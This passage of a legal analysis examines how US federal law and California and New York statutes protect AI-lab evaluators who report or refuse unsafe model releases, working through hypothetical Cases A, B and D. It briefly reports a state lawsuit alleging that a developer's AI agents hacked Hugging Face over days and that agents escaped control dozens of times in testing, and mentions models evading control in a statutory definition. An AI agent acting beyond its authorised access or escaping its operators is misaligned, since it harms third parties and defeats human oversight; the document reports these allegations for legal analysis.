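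Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who provide information or assist an investigation, so an evaluator who refuses an order also needs to explain why. SEC rules required Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew his research, and UBS later fired him. A jury found for him, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court held that he did not have to prove that UBS meant to retaliate. An appeals court ordered a new trial in 2025 because of a separate problem with the jury instructions. If Murray had silently refused to change his reports, he would probably have had no claim under the Act.

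### What a stock market listing changes

Sarbanes-Oxley covers companies that have registered shares with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, along with subsidiaries whose results appear in their accounts. It therefore protects evaluators at Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to have listed their shares by early December 2026, although the press expected Anthropic to do so. The duty to file reports normally begins when the SEC declares a company's registration effective, so an evaluator fired the week before might have no claim under the Act. The same rule applies to SpaceX, which filed a prospectus this year, and through it to the staff of xAI.

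Sarbanes-Oxley sometimes protects employees of a private company that works for a listed one. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the law protected employees of private firms that managed the Fidelity mutual funds, which had no employees of their own. An OpenAI evaluator could argue that OpenAI is similarly a contractor for Microsoft. The argument would probably fail unless the reported fraud concerned Microsoft's shareholders, because lower courts have been reluctant to extend *Lawson* to every supplier of a listed company.

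### Reporting to the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 can protect employees of private companies, because these companies also commit securities fraud if they deceive their investors. But it protects only employees who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the data-centre owner Digital Realty, said the company had fired him for reporting suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not told the SEC, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as somebody who reports to the SEC.

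Like Somers, an evaluator at a private developer who tells only a manager therefore has no Dodd-Frank claim. The evaluator also lacks the Sarbanes-Oxley claim that Somers could have brought if he had filed in time. An evaluator who reported to the SEC in writing before being dismissed might have a Dodd-Frank claim for reinstatement and double back pay, but might have to take it to private arbitration. Congress barred employers from requiring arbitration of Sarbanes-Oxley claims, but appeals courts have held that the bar does not cover Dodd-Frank retaliation claims.

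The SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) puts total awards at more than $2.2 billion since 2012.

A separate SEC rule forbids anyone from impeding a person's report of a possible securities violation to the agency. A company can break this rule just by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award.

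In July 2024 OpenAI employees accused the company of breaking the same rule. According to Wilson and colleagues, their complaint alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive whistleblower awards and get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. It also alleged that OpenAI had deceived investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. The complaint was unresolved in June 2025, and no outcome is known since. The SEC can fine a company for impeding reports, but the fine does not compensate a dismissed employee, who needs a separate retaliation claim.

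### Refusing dangerous work

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids employers to punish employees for complaining about health and safety at work. Employees must file a complaint with OSHA within 30 days of the retaliation. The Secretary of Labor then decides whether to take the employer to court, since employees cannot sue under the section themselves.

The law also protects a narrow right to refuse work. At a Whirlpool factory in Marion, Ohio, maintenance staff had to walk on a wire screen that hung about 20 feet above the floor and caught parts falling from a conveyor. In June 1974 a worker fell through it and died. Twelve days later, two others refused an order to work on the screen. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them in writing. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a Department of Labor regulation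 protecting such refusals. To be protected, employees must reasonably believe that they face death or serious injury and that there is too little time to call in the authorities. They must also have no reasonable alternative and, where possible, have asked the employer to remove the danger.

The regulation covers dangers to which the job exposes the employee, so people who evaluate dangerous AI models would rarely qualify. An employee told to stand beside a robot controlled by an untested model might qualify, but one who fears that a model will help terrorists next year would not.

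### Developers that sell to the government

Two laws about government money are more useful to evaluators, although they apply only if the developer has federal business. The False Claims Act protects lawful efforts to stop fraud on the government, which can include refusing to take part. In 2017, a federal appeals court held that a Connecticut ambulance worker's refusal to falsify a report could count as an effort to stop a false claim. The worker, Paul Fabula, had been asked to falsify it so that his employer could bill Medicare, the public health insurance programme.

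Fabula's case resembles Case A, in which an evaluator refuses to sign an incomplete test report. The refusal may be protected if the developer will use that report to get paid by a federal agency. The evaluator would still have to connect the missing tests to the government's decision to pay, for example by showing that the contract required them.

The federal contractor law covers disclosures of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a law. It doesn't expressly require the danger to arise from the contract, though a developer would probably argue that it must. A similar law covers defence contractors. An evaluator at a developer with federal contracts who reports such a danger to the company's own investigators therefore has a reasonable claim today, but neither law mentions refusals.

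Congress may strengthen the contractor law. The Senate passed the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* in April 2026, and the House took up its own version, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026). The House bill is meant to protect contractors when a federal official orders the reprisal. A version from the previous Congress would also have protected employees who refused to break a law relating to a contract.

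### Trade secrets

An evaluator who reports a danger may need to hand over test results that the developer considers trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 grants immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or lawyers, provided they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal.

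This immunity applies only to suspected violations of law, so it may not cover an evaluator who reports a model that is dangerous but legal. It also does not prohibit the employer from firing the person who made the disclosure. Wilson and colleagues argue that employees can often manage without the immunity, because a finding that a model is dangerous may not be a trade secret even if the testing method is.

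### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at any business that affects commerce, so both an evaluator at OpenAI and an employee of a hospital that uses a diagnostic model could invoke it.

The bill would protect three kinds of report:

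- Any violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI.
- A security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system.
- A failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

In each case a reasonable belief would be enough. Employees could report to a manager, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, a regulator or law enforcement agency, or a member of Congress. Bullock and Arnold consider the third category the most important, because a company might not clearly break any law by releasing a model that it knew could carry out devastating cyberattacks. They add that the bill probably would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms, or disclosures to the media and watchdog groups.

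Courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" in cases about federal employees. Teresa Chambers, the head of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that thinner patrols had led to more accidents on a parkway near Washington, and the government fired her. A federal appeals court said that judges should consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is, and in 2010 it held that her warning was protected. Under this test, an evaluator who shows that a model due for release on Friday gives working instructions for a weapon would have a strong case, but a colleague who thinks that AI in general may escape human control within a decade would have a weaker one, even though that harm would be far greater.

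An employee who won a retaliation claim would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, other compensation and legal costs. Employees could not waive these rights by contract, so employers could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against a protected disclosure or force the dispute into arbitration.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis published by AIWI, say the bill has a six-year time limit. But that limit applies to lawsuits, which an employee can bring only after complaining to the Department of Labor and waiting 180 days. Those complaints follow the procedure in the aviation law AIR21, which allows 90 days to file. An evaluator who waited six months to complain might therefore lose the right to sue as well.

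The bill protects disclosures and help with investigations, but not refusals. An evaluator fired for emailing a manager about a missing test would have a claim, unless the company could show that it would have fired them anyway for refusing to sign the report.

### Proposed amendments and objections

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to also protect people who refuse an order that they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state law on AI. Federal employees already have similar protection. The change would make the bill much more useful to evaluators who work to rule, but it would not protect them for refusing an order that was dangerous but legal. Nor would it protect the five evaluators in Case B, who agree to delay a release, unless somebody had ordered them to break a law.

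They also want to remove the words about failing to respond appropriately. They argue that, as the bill stands, an employee must show both a danger and an inadequate response, and the company can defend itself by pointing to almost any measure it took. The reasonable-belief standard reduces this problem, because an employee who was wrong about the company's response could still be protected. The words could do more harm to an evaluator who reports a danger on the day they discover it, before the company has had time to respond.

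Their other proposals include:

- Covering violations of state AI laws, so that a breach of California's rules on safety frameworks would count.
- Covering staff of outside organisations that test models without being paid by the developer.
- Counting lost shares as part of back pay.
- Presuming retaliation if the employer punishes somebody within 90 days of a report.
- Protecting public disclosures when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

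The last proposal would be the most controversial. Bullock and Arnold defend the bill's narrower list of recipients, arguing that a broader law might let disgruntled employees pass technical secrets to competitors. They had seen little opposition to the bill by June 2025.

The bill covers many employers and many uses of AI, possibly too many. The law student Ben Gantt considers that breadth an advantage over California's law, which protects fewer employees and mostly concerns catastrophic risks. But it could also turn many technical disagreements into federal claims, as one of the appeals courts feared in the nuclear inspectors' cases. The requirement that a danger be substantial and specific should exclude most of these disagreements.

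### Federal proposals in 2026

As far as is known, the bill had not become law by early December 2026. The last action BillTrack50 lists is its referral to a Senate committee in May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) considered this its best chance of a vote. The House had passed its version of the defence bill by mid-October, and a Senate committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). There is no known sign that the amendment survived.

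*The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), which circulated in the House in June, includes a whistleblower section. Its definition of an "AI violation" covers only breaches of federal law, but the draft also protects disclosures and conduct listed in the whistleblower law for federal employees. That list includes reporting substantial and specific dangers and refusing to obey an order that would require the employee to break the law. On this reading, the draft would protect refusals that Grassley's bill leaves out. A company could reply that those provisions concern only civil servants, so Congress would do better to spell out the protection in full.

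In July, members of both parties introduced a narrower bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no protection for whistleblowers, but the bill would still work well with Grassley's. If federal law required a developer to follow its framework, skipping a required test would become a federal violation that Grassley's bill would let employees report.

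The FRONTIER Act would also override some state rules on catastrophic AI risks, including parts of California's. If Congress passed it but not Grassley's bill, evaluators might lose some state protection with no federal replacement. Neither bill looked close to passing in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor by then.

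The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In December, Reuters reported that six of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord contains no known promise not to retaliate against employees. The auditors may give evaluators another place to report a skipped test, but a voluntary accord does not make such a report a protected disclosure.

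### Cases A and D under federal law

In Case A, the evaluator's best claim depends on who will rely on the incomplete report. If a federal agency will pay for the model because of the report, the False Claims Act may protect the refusal itself. If the company will use the report to reassure investors, the evaluator needs to say that, because saying only "these tests are incomplete" is probably not reporting fraud. At a listed company such as Google, an email telling a manager that the report would mislead shareholders could protect the evaluator under Sarbanes-Oxley. At a private developer, the evaluator would need to send that information to the SEC before being fired.

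Grassley's bill would improve the evaluator's position only slightly. It would protect the evaluator for telling the manager about a specific danger that the missing tests might have revealed, even at a private company with no government contracts, but still not for refusing to sign.

In Case D, one evaluator sends the draft report to an outside safety group. Nearly every federal claim would fail because of that choice of recipient. Two Boeing auditors gave a Seattle newspaper information about the company's internal controls, and they argued that a story could alert Congress or regulators to the problem. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them because the media are not on its list of recipients. Safety groups aren't on the list either. The evaluator could also be liable for disclosing trade secrets.

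The same draft would be more likely to be protected if the evaluator sent it to a congressional committee. Sarbanes-Oxley would protect that disclosure at a listed company if it concerned fraud, and the contractor law might protect it if it showed a specific danger to the public. Grassley's bill would extend protection to evaluators at developers outside both laws, but it would not protect the evaluator in Case D, because it does not cover disclosures to the people who received the report.

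## California and New York law on refusing and reporting

California's general whistleblower law expressly protects employees who refuse an order, which most federal whistleblower laws do not. It protects only refusals to break the law, so it did little for AI evaluators while safety frameworks were voluntary. In January 2026, a new California statute, SB 53, began requiring the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. New York law can also protect employees who refuse an order that is legal but dangerous.

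### Reporting and refusing under section 1102.5

California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees in every industry who report a breach of law or refuse to take part in one. Advocate's *Protecting whistleblowers* explains that reporting and refusing are the basis for separate claims.

To be protected, an employee who reports needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a federal, state or local law or regulation. The employee may report to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Under Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), the protection applies even if reporting is part of the employee's job. Evaluators need that rule because their employer pays them to report problems.

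In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a bartender who complained to her bar's owner about unpaid wages had disclosed a violation, even if the owner already knew of it. An evaluator can therefore make a protected report to the same manager who told the team to skip a test.

The section also protects some people who have reported nothing. An employer may not punish an employee whom it perceives to be a whistleblower, according to CSUDH's workplace notice *Whistleblower Protection Act*. It also may not punish someone for being a whistleblower's relative, which matters in San Francisco, where couples often both work in AI.

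Employees who refuse have a harder case to prove than those who report. California's clause on refusals, which FindLaw reproduces, covers refusing to take part in an activity "that would result in a violation" of a law or regulation, and does not mention reasonable belief. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a case brought by a county environmental health official, a California appeals court held that the activity must actually break the law, and that whether it does is a legal question. An evaluator who honestly misreads a statute may therefore be protected for reporting the supposed breach but not for refusing to take part in it. By contrast, in the railway conductor Curtis Rookaird's federal case, the Ninth Circuit accepted a reasonable mistake about whether the rules required his brake test.

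An evaluator who plans to refuse should also tell a manager in writing which law the order would break. If a judge later decides that the order was legal, the evaluator can still rely on the report.

Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secret information. A developer could cite this exception against an evaluator who sent test results to a state agency, although federal law gives some immunity for such disclosures. The exception should rarely affect a report to a manager who is already entitled to see the results.

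### The duty to follow a published framework

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that fails to comply with its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for that penalty.

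A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. xAI has probably become large since SpaceX bought it, because affiliates' revenue counts. A San Francisco Public Press investigation treats Anthropic as another large firm subject to the Act.

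Together, SB 53 and section 1102.5 give evaluators at these companies an argument for refusing to skip a test:

1. SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its published framework.
2. The framework says that staff will run a particular test before a model is released.
3. A manager orders an evaluator to approve the model without that test.
4. Carrying out the order would lead the developer to break a state statute.
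5. Section 1102.5 forbids the developer to punish the evaluator for refusing to take part.

The argument should hold even though SB 53 places the duty on the company and not on the evaluator, because section 1102.5 protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would result in a violation, whoever commits it. It should not matter that only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, because the evaluator would be suing over the dismissal. SB 53 provides that its own whistleblower clauses do not limit section 1102.5, so the legislature evidently expected the two laws to work together.

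No court is known to have ruled on this argument. It is sound in principle, but it works only if the evaluator can identify a breach of the framework.

### How a developer could answer

A developer's best answer may be that it never promised the test in its framework. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including setting danger thresholds, applying safeguards, and reviewing both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The Act does not specify which tests to run or how often to repeat them. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law.

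In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. An evaluator who had refused to help release the model would have been protected only if a judge accepted the Midas Project's reading, because under *Nejadian* reasonably believing it would not have been enough.

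The named test may also appear only in the team's internal procedures. The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, and an evaluator could argue that this includes detailed internal instructions. The developer's argument that it doesn't is stronger, because the Act requires developers to publish their frameworks, and nobody expects them to publish every laboratory procedure. But if the developer promises in its framework that staff will follow those procedures, skipping one may breach the framework.

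A developer can also amend its framework. When it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not specify whether the change can take effect before it is published. A company might tell an evaluator that its leaders have already dropped a test, then publish the change three weeks later. The evaluator could answer that the company must still comply with the published framework. Even if a court rejected that argument, a manager who skips a test to meet a deadline has not amended the framework.

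Some frameworks contain exceptions. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If the company uses such an exception properly, it has complied with its framework, so there is no breach for the evaluator to refuse to take part in.

SB 53 separately prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework. This gives an evaluator another argument against signing an inaccurate report that the company will rely on in public. The developer has a defence if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. That defence covers only statements, so it does not excuse skipping the test.

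The law may also encourage developers to adopt weaker policies. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) warned of this effect if whistleblowers were protected only when a company breaks its own policies. It recommended protecting reports of serious danger whether or not anyone had broken a policy. SB 53 partly follows that advice for reports, but an evaluator who refuses still has to identify a breach of law.

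### Alleged breaches and California's lawsuit

No penalty under SB 53 is known as of early December 2026, but the Midas Project has accused OpenAI of a further breach since February. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI failed to publish promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on loss of control. An employee with reasonable cause to believe the claim could report it under section 1102.5 without waiting for the state to act.

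At the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI after its AI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) added that the department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it accuses the company of breaking its internal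 policies and misleading the public about its safeguards.

The case could help evaluators, although it doesn't involve a dismissal. If a court finds that OpenAI broke the law by testing models without the safeguards it had described to the public, an employee who refuses to run a similar experiment could cite the ruling. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). An employee who gives the Attorney General the missing information would be using a channel that both section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect.

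### SB 53's own whistleblower clauses

SB 53 added separate protections to the Labor Code for "covered employees" of frontier developers, defined as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks this phrase could cover either most people whose work relates to safety, even information security staff, or only the team that handles catastrophic risks. An evaluator who tests a model for dangerous abilities before release should qualify on either reading.

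Covered employees may report a breach of SB 53's safety and transparency rules. They may also report activities that pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. In both cases they need reasonable cause to believe what they report.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. The developer's model must be foreseeably capable of contributing materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

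- Give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- Evade the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes lawful federal government activity and information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not meet the threshold, and neither would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. A cyberattack of any size also does not count if a person directs the model to carry it out. An evaluator who finds that a model helps criminals break into hospitals might therefore have to look for a breach of the company's framework instead of relying on the danger itself.

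Covered employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. "Federal authority" might not include members of Congress. The list omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports of safety incidents, but employees can still report a breach of law to that office under section 1102.5.

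Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the employee on the investigation each month and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter, except any whom the report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee whose suspicion turns out to have little basis could therefore lose that protection if the company identifies who sent the report, which may not take long at a company with six biological-risk evaluators.

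SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, which Gantt regards as one of its broader provisions. Unlike section 1102.5, its whistleblower clauses contain no exception for trade secrets. A dismissed employee can ask a court for an order against the retaliation while the case continues, and the court must consider whether the dismissal would discourage colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal, and it could matter more than damages to an employee who might otherwise wait years for relief.

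The clauses do not mention refusals. An evaluator who stops work because a model could help someone make a biological weapon is protected for telling the Attorney General about the danger, but not for stopping. To protect the refusal, the evaluator must rely on section 1102.5 and identify a law that continuing the work would break.

### The dispute over the September 2025 amendments

Critics say SB 53's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, let companies weaken these protections in the last weeks before the bill passed. According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited coverage to employees in safety roles and narrowed what they could report. An analysis for the California Assembly confirms that the legislature narrowed the bill to address opposition, including by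 dropping independent audits planned to start in 2030.

Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, said a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, arguing that protecting too many people would let some use the law unfairly against companies, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the amendments.

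The critics are right about who lost protection but overstate what the Act requires an employee to show. The San Francisco Public Press says that employees are generally unprotected until someone has been harmed, unless they are predicting a catastrophe. Most critical safety incidents, as SB 53 defines them, do involve actual harm, but that definition determines which employees are covered and which incidents companies must report, not what a covered employee may disclose. A covered employee may report a breach of the Act before it hurts anyone. Rosenberg also overlooks the words "reasonable cause to believe", under which an employee need not prove how many people would die.

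Section 1102.5 fills much of the remaining gap because it protects any employee in California who reports a breach of law, including a breach of SB 53. A recruiter or accountant at OpenAI who learns that the company has skipped a required test is protected for telling the Attorney General. However, these laws do not protect employees outside safety roles who report a danger that breaks no law. Section 1102.5 also does not cover independent contractors, whom developers often hire to attack or evaluate their models, although some long-term contractors may persuade a court that they are employees.

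Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the Act but welcomed its internal reporting channel and its requirement to inform employees of their rights. The Act deters retaliation only weakly, because the civil penalty is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation. A large developer therefore has more to fear from the employee's own lawsuit.

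### Why outside safety groups do not count

California protects reports to government and to the right people inside the company, but it has no equivalent protection for reports to private safety organisations or the press. This became controversial in October 2026, after OpenAI fired three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety group. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) quoted Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who said he knew of no law protecting such a disclosure. Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect it, but he did not judge whether OpenAI was right to fire them.

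The best reason for this limit is that an outside group can publish what it receives or pass it to a competitor. The Attorney General must consider trade secrets and security before passing on a report from a covered employee, and SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law. The law does not require a safety group to take the same care, though the group may promise to.

A safety group may understand a test result better than a state lawyer does. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of law, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make a company change its behaviour. An employee could follow the rules exactly and see nothing happen. SB 53 does not expressly protect an employee who then goes public, even if the danger is imminent.

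The limit can also affect a developer's own evaluators when they speak to an outside organisation that the developer has invited in. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would let outside organisations such as METR verify its safety practices. METR's staff are not government officials or Anthropic employees, so telling them about a skipped test does not clearly qualify as a protected report. Anthropic may have authorised the conversation, which would make it hard to claim a breach of confidentiality, but the evaluator would be safer reporting the skipped test to a manager first.

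### New York's section 740

New York Labor Law section 740 is the best of these laws for employees who refuse dangerous orders. Before 2022 it protected them only if the employer had actually broken a law and created a danger to public health or safety. Since the legislature rewrote it, it has protected employees who disclose, object to or refuse to take part in an activity, policy or practice that they reasonably believe either breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

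An evaluator in New York could therefore refuse to help release a model that gives working instructions for a weapon, without having to identify a law that the release would break. The evaluator's belief that the release is dangerous must be reasonable, but it need not be correct. The danger does not have to threaten 50 people. As under Grassley's bill, a general fear about AI would probably not be specific enough.

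The law also covers former employees and individual contractors. They may report to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes members of Congress, state legislators, courts, regulators and law enforcement agencies. An employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, but not if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious or the employee reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence. An employee has two years to sue and can ask for a jury.

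| | Section 1102.5, California | SB 53's whistleblower clauses, California | Section 740, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | All employees | Frontier developers' employees in safety roles | Employees, former employees, individual contractors |
| Reporting a danger that breaks no law | No | Only a catastrophic risk | Yes, if substantial and specific |
| Refusing to break the law | Yes, if the act would really be a breach | Not mentioned | Yes, on a reasonable belief |
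| Refusing something dangerous but legal | No | Not mentioned | Yes, on a reasonable belief |
| Telling a safety group or the press | No | No | No |

New York's courts have declined to create a general public-policy exception to at-will employment, but Section 740 gives evaluators there some of the protection such an exception would provide.

### The RAISE Act and other state bills

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, contains no separate protection for whistleblowers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. According to the San Francisco Public Press, OpenAI and a political group funded by technology investors had lobbied Hochul to bring the bill into line with SB 53. The bill's sponsors resisted and kept some of its stronger accountability provisions. They left whistleblower protection to section 740, which was already broader than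 SB 53.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to put a written safety framework into practice. A New York evaluator who refuses to skip a test could then cite a breach of that duty as well as the danger. Citing the breach will help most when the test is important but the evaluator does not yet know what it would show.

Ziosi reports that SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois. Illinois's general whistleblower law already protects an employee who refuses an activity in the good-faith belief that it would break the law, which is a more forgiving test than California's. A transparency bill there would therefore be especially useful to evaluators if it also required developers to comply with what they publish. Bullock and Arnold note that Illinois employees may also report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

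California lawmakers took up auditing again in a 2026 bill, which is not known to have become law by early December. Outside audits could help a dismissed evaluator by producing independent evidence that the company had skipped a test. But employees would speak to these auditors at their own risk unless the law protected disclosures to them, as with the auditors promised under the White House accord.

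### Federal attempts to override state law

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations. The order also threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that kept them. It did not repeal SB 53, which remains in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

Congress has considered overriding state AI laws. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override would apply to laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws, impose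 a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Neither draft is known to have become law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the November elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could lead to a federal standard.

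SB 53's framework duty and whistleblower clauses would be most at risk from a federal override because they regulate AI developers directly. Section 1102.5 and section 740 apply to employers generally, so they would probably survive. But section 1102.5 depends on a breach of some other law. If Congress cancelled California's framework duty without replacing it, an evaluator who refused to skip a framework test would usually lose protection for that refusal.

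If Congress replaced the state duty with a federal one, as the FRONTIER Act would, California evaluators could refuse an order to break the federal law, because Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal as well as state statutes. Their colleagues in Texas would have no comparable state law to rely on.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. A developer working for the military could cite this exception if its contract required a delivery that its safety framework would delay.

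### Cases A, B and D in California and New York

In Case A, the evaluator refuses an order to sign an incomplete test report. In California, the evaluator has a good claim if the published framework requires the missing repeat runs and the company will use the report to release the model or to claim compliance. Signing would then help the company break SB 53. If the framework promises only "appropriate testing", a judge may find no breach, and the refusal would then be unprotected even if it was sensible.

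An evaluator might explain in a written refusal that the framework requires three runs and that the team did one but reported otherwise. This would count as a report under section 1102.5 and, at a frontier developer, probably under SB 53. The evaluator would need only reasonable cause to believe there was a breach, but even that might be hard to show if the company planned to finish the runs before release and the team's report was an internal draft.

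In New York, the same evaluator could win without relying on the framework, but would have to explain why the missing runs mattered. If the single run suggested that the model could help someone produce a toxin, and repeat runs would have shown whether the result was a fluke, releasing the model without them could reasonably look like a specific danger to the public. It would not look like one if the missing runs only measured how often the model gives wrong restaurant opening times.

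The five evaluators in Case B agree to use the full ten days to delay the release. Nobody has ordered them to skip anything, so under California law they have not refused to take part in a breach. If their manager demanded the results in four days without the repeat runs, and the framework required those runs, each evaluator could lawfully refuse to skip them. The evaluators would still have no protection for the days they spent waiting afterwards.

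New York law would help the five employees only if they named the danger instead of relying on the timetable. If they told their supervisor that they would not help release this model because it had shown a particular dangerous ability, section 740 might protect that refusal. It would not protect an agreement to work slowly based on their belief that the industry is moving too fast. Silence would hurt them under either state's law, because working slowly without explanation gives the employer neither a report nor a refusal.

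In Case D, the evaluator sends the draft report to an outside safety group and has no good claim in either state. The evaluator could instead have sent it to California's Attorney General, whose office runs a whistleblower hotline, if the draft gave reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken SB 53 or created a catastrophic risk. In New York, the evaluator could have told a supervisor and then gone to a public body. After sending the draft to the group, the evaluator has one narrow argument under California's section 1102.5, which also forbids retaliation against an employee who the company believes may report to the government. If the evaluator had asked the group to help prepare a complaint to the Attorney General, and the company knew this, a court might accept that the company fired the evaluator to prevent the complaint. The company would answer that it fired the evaluator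 for sending the draft to the group.

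## Dismissals at AI developers and proof of the real reason

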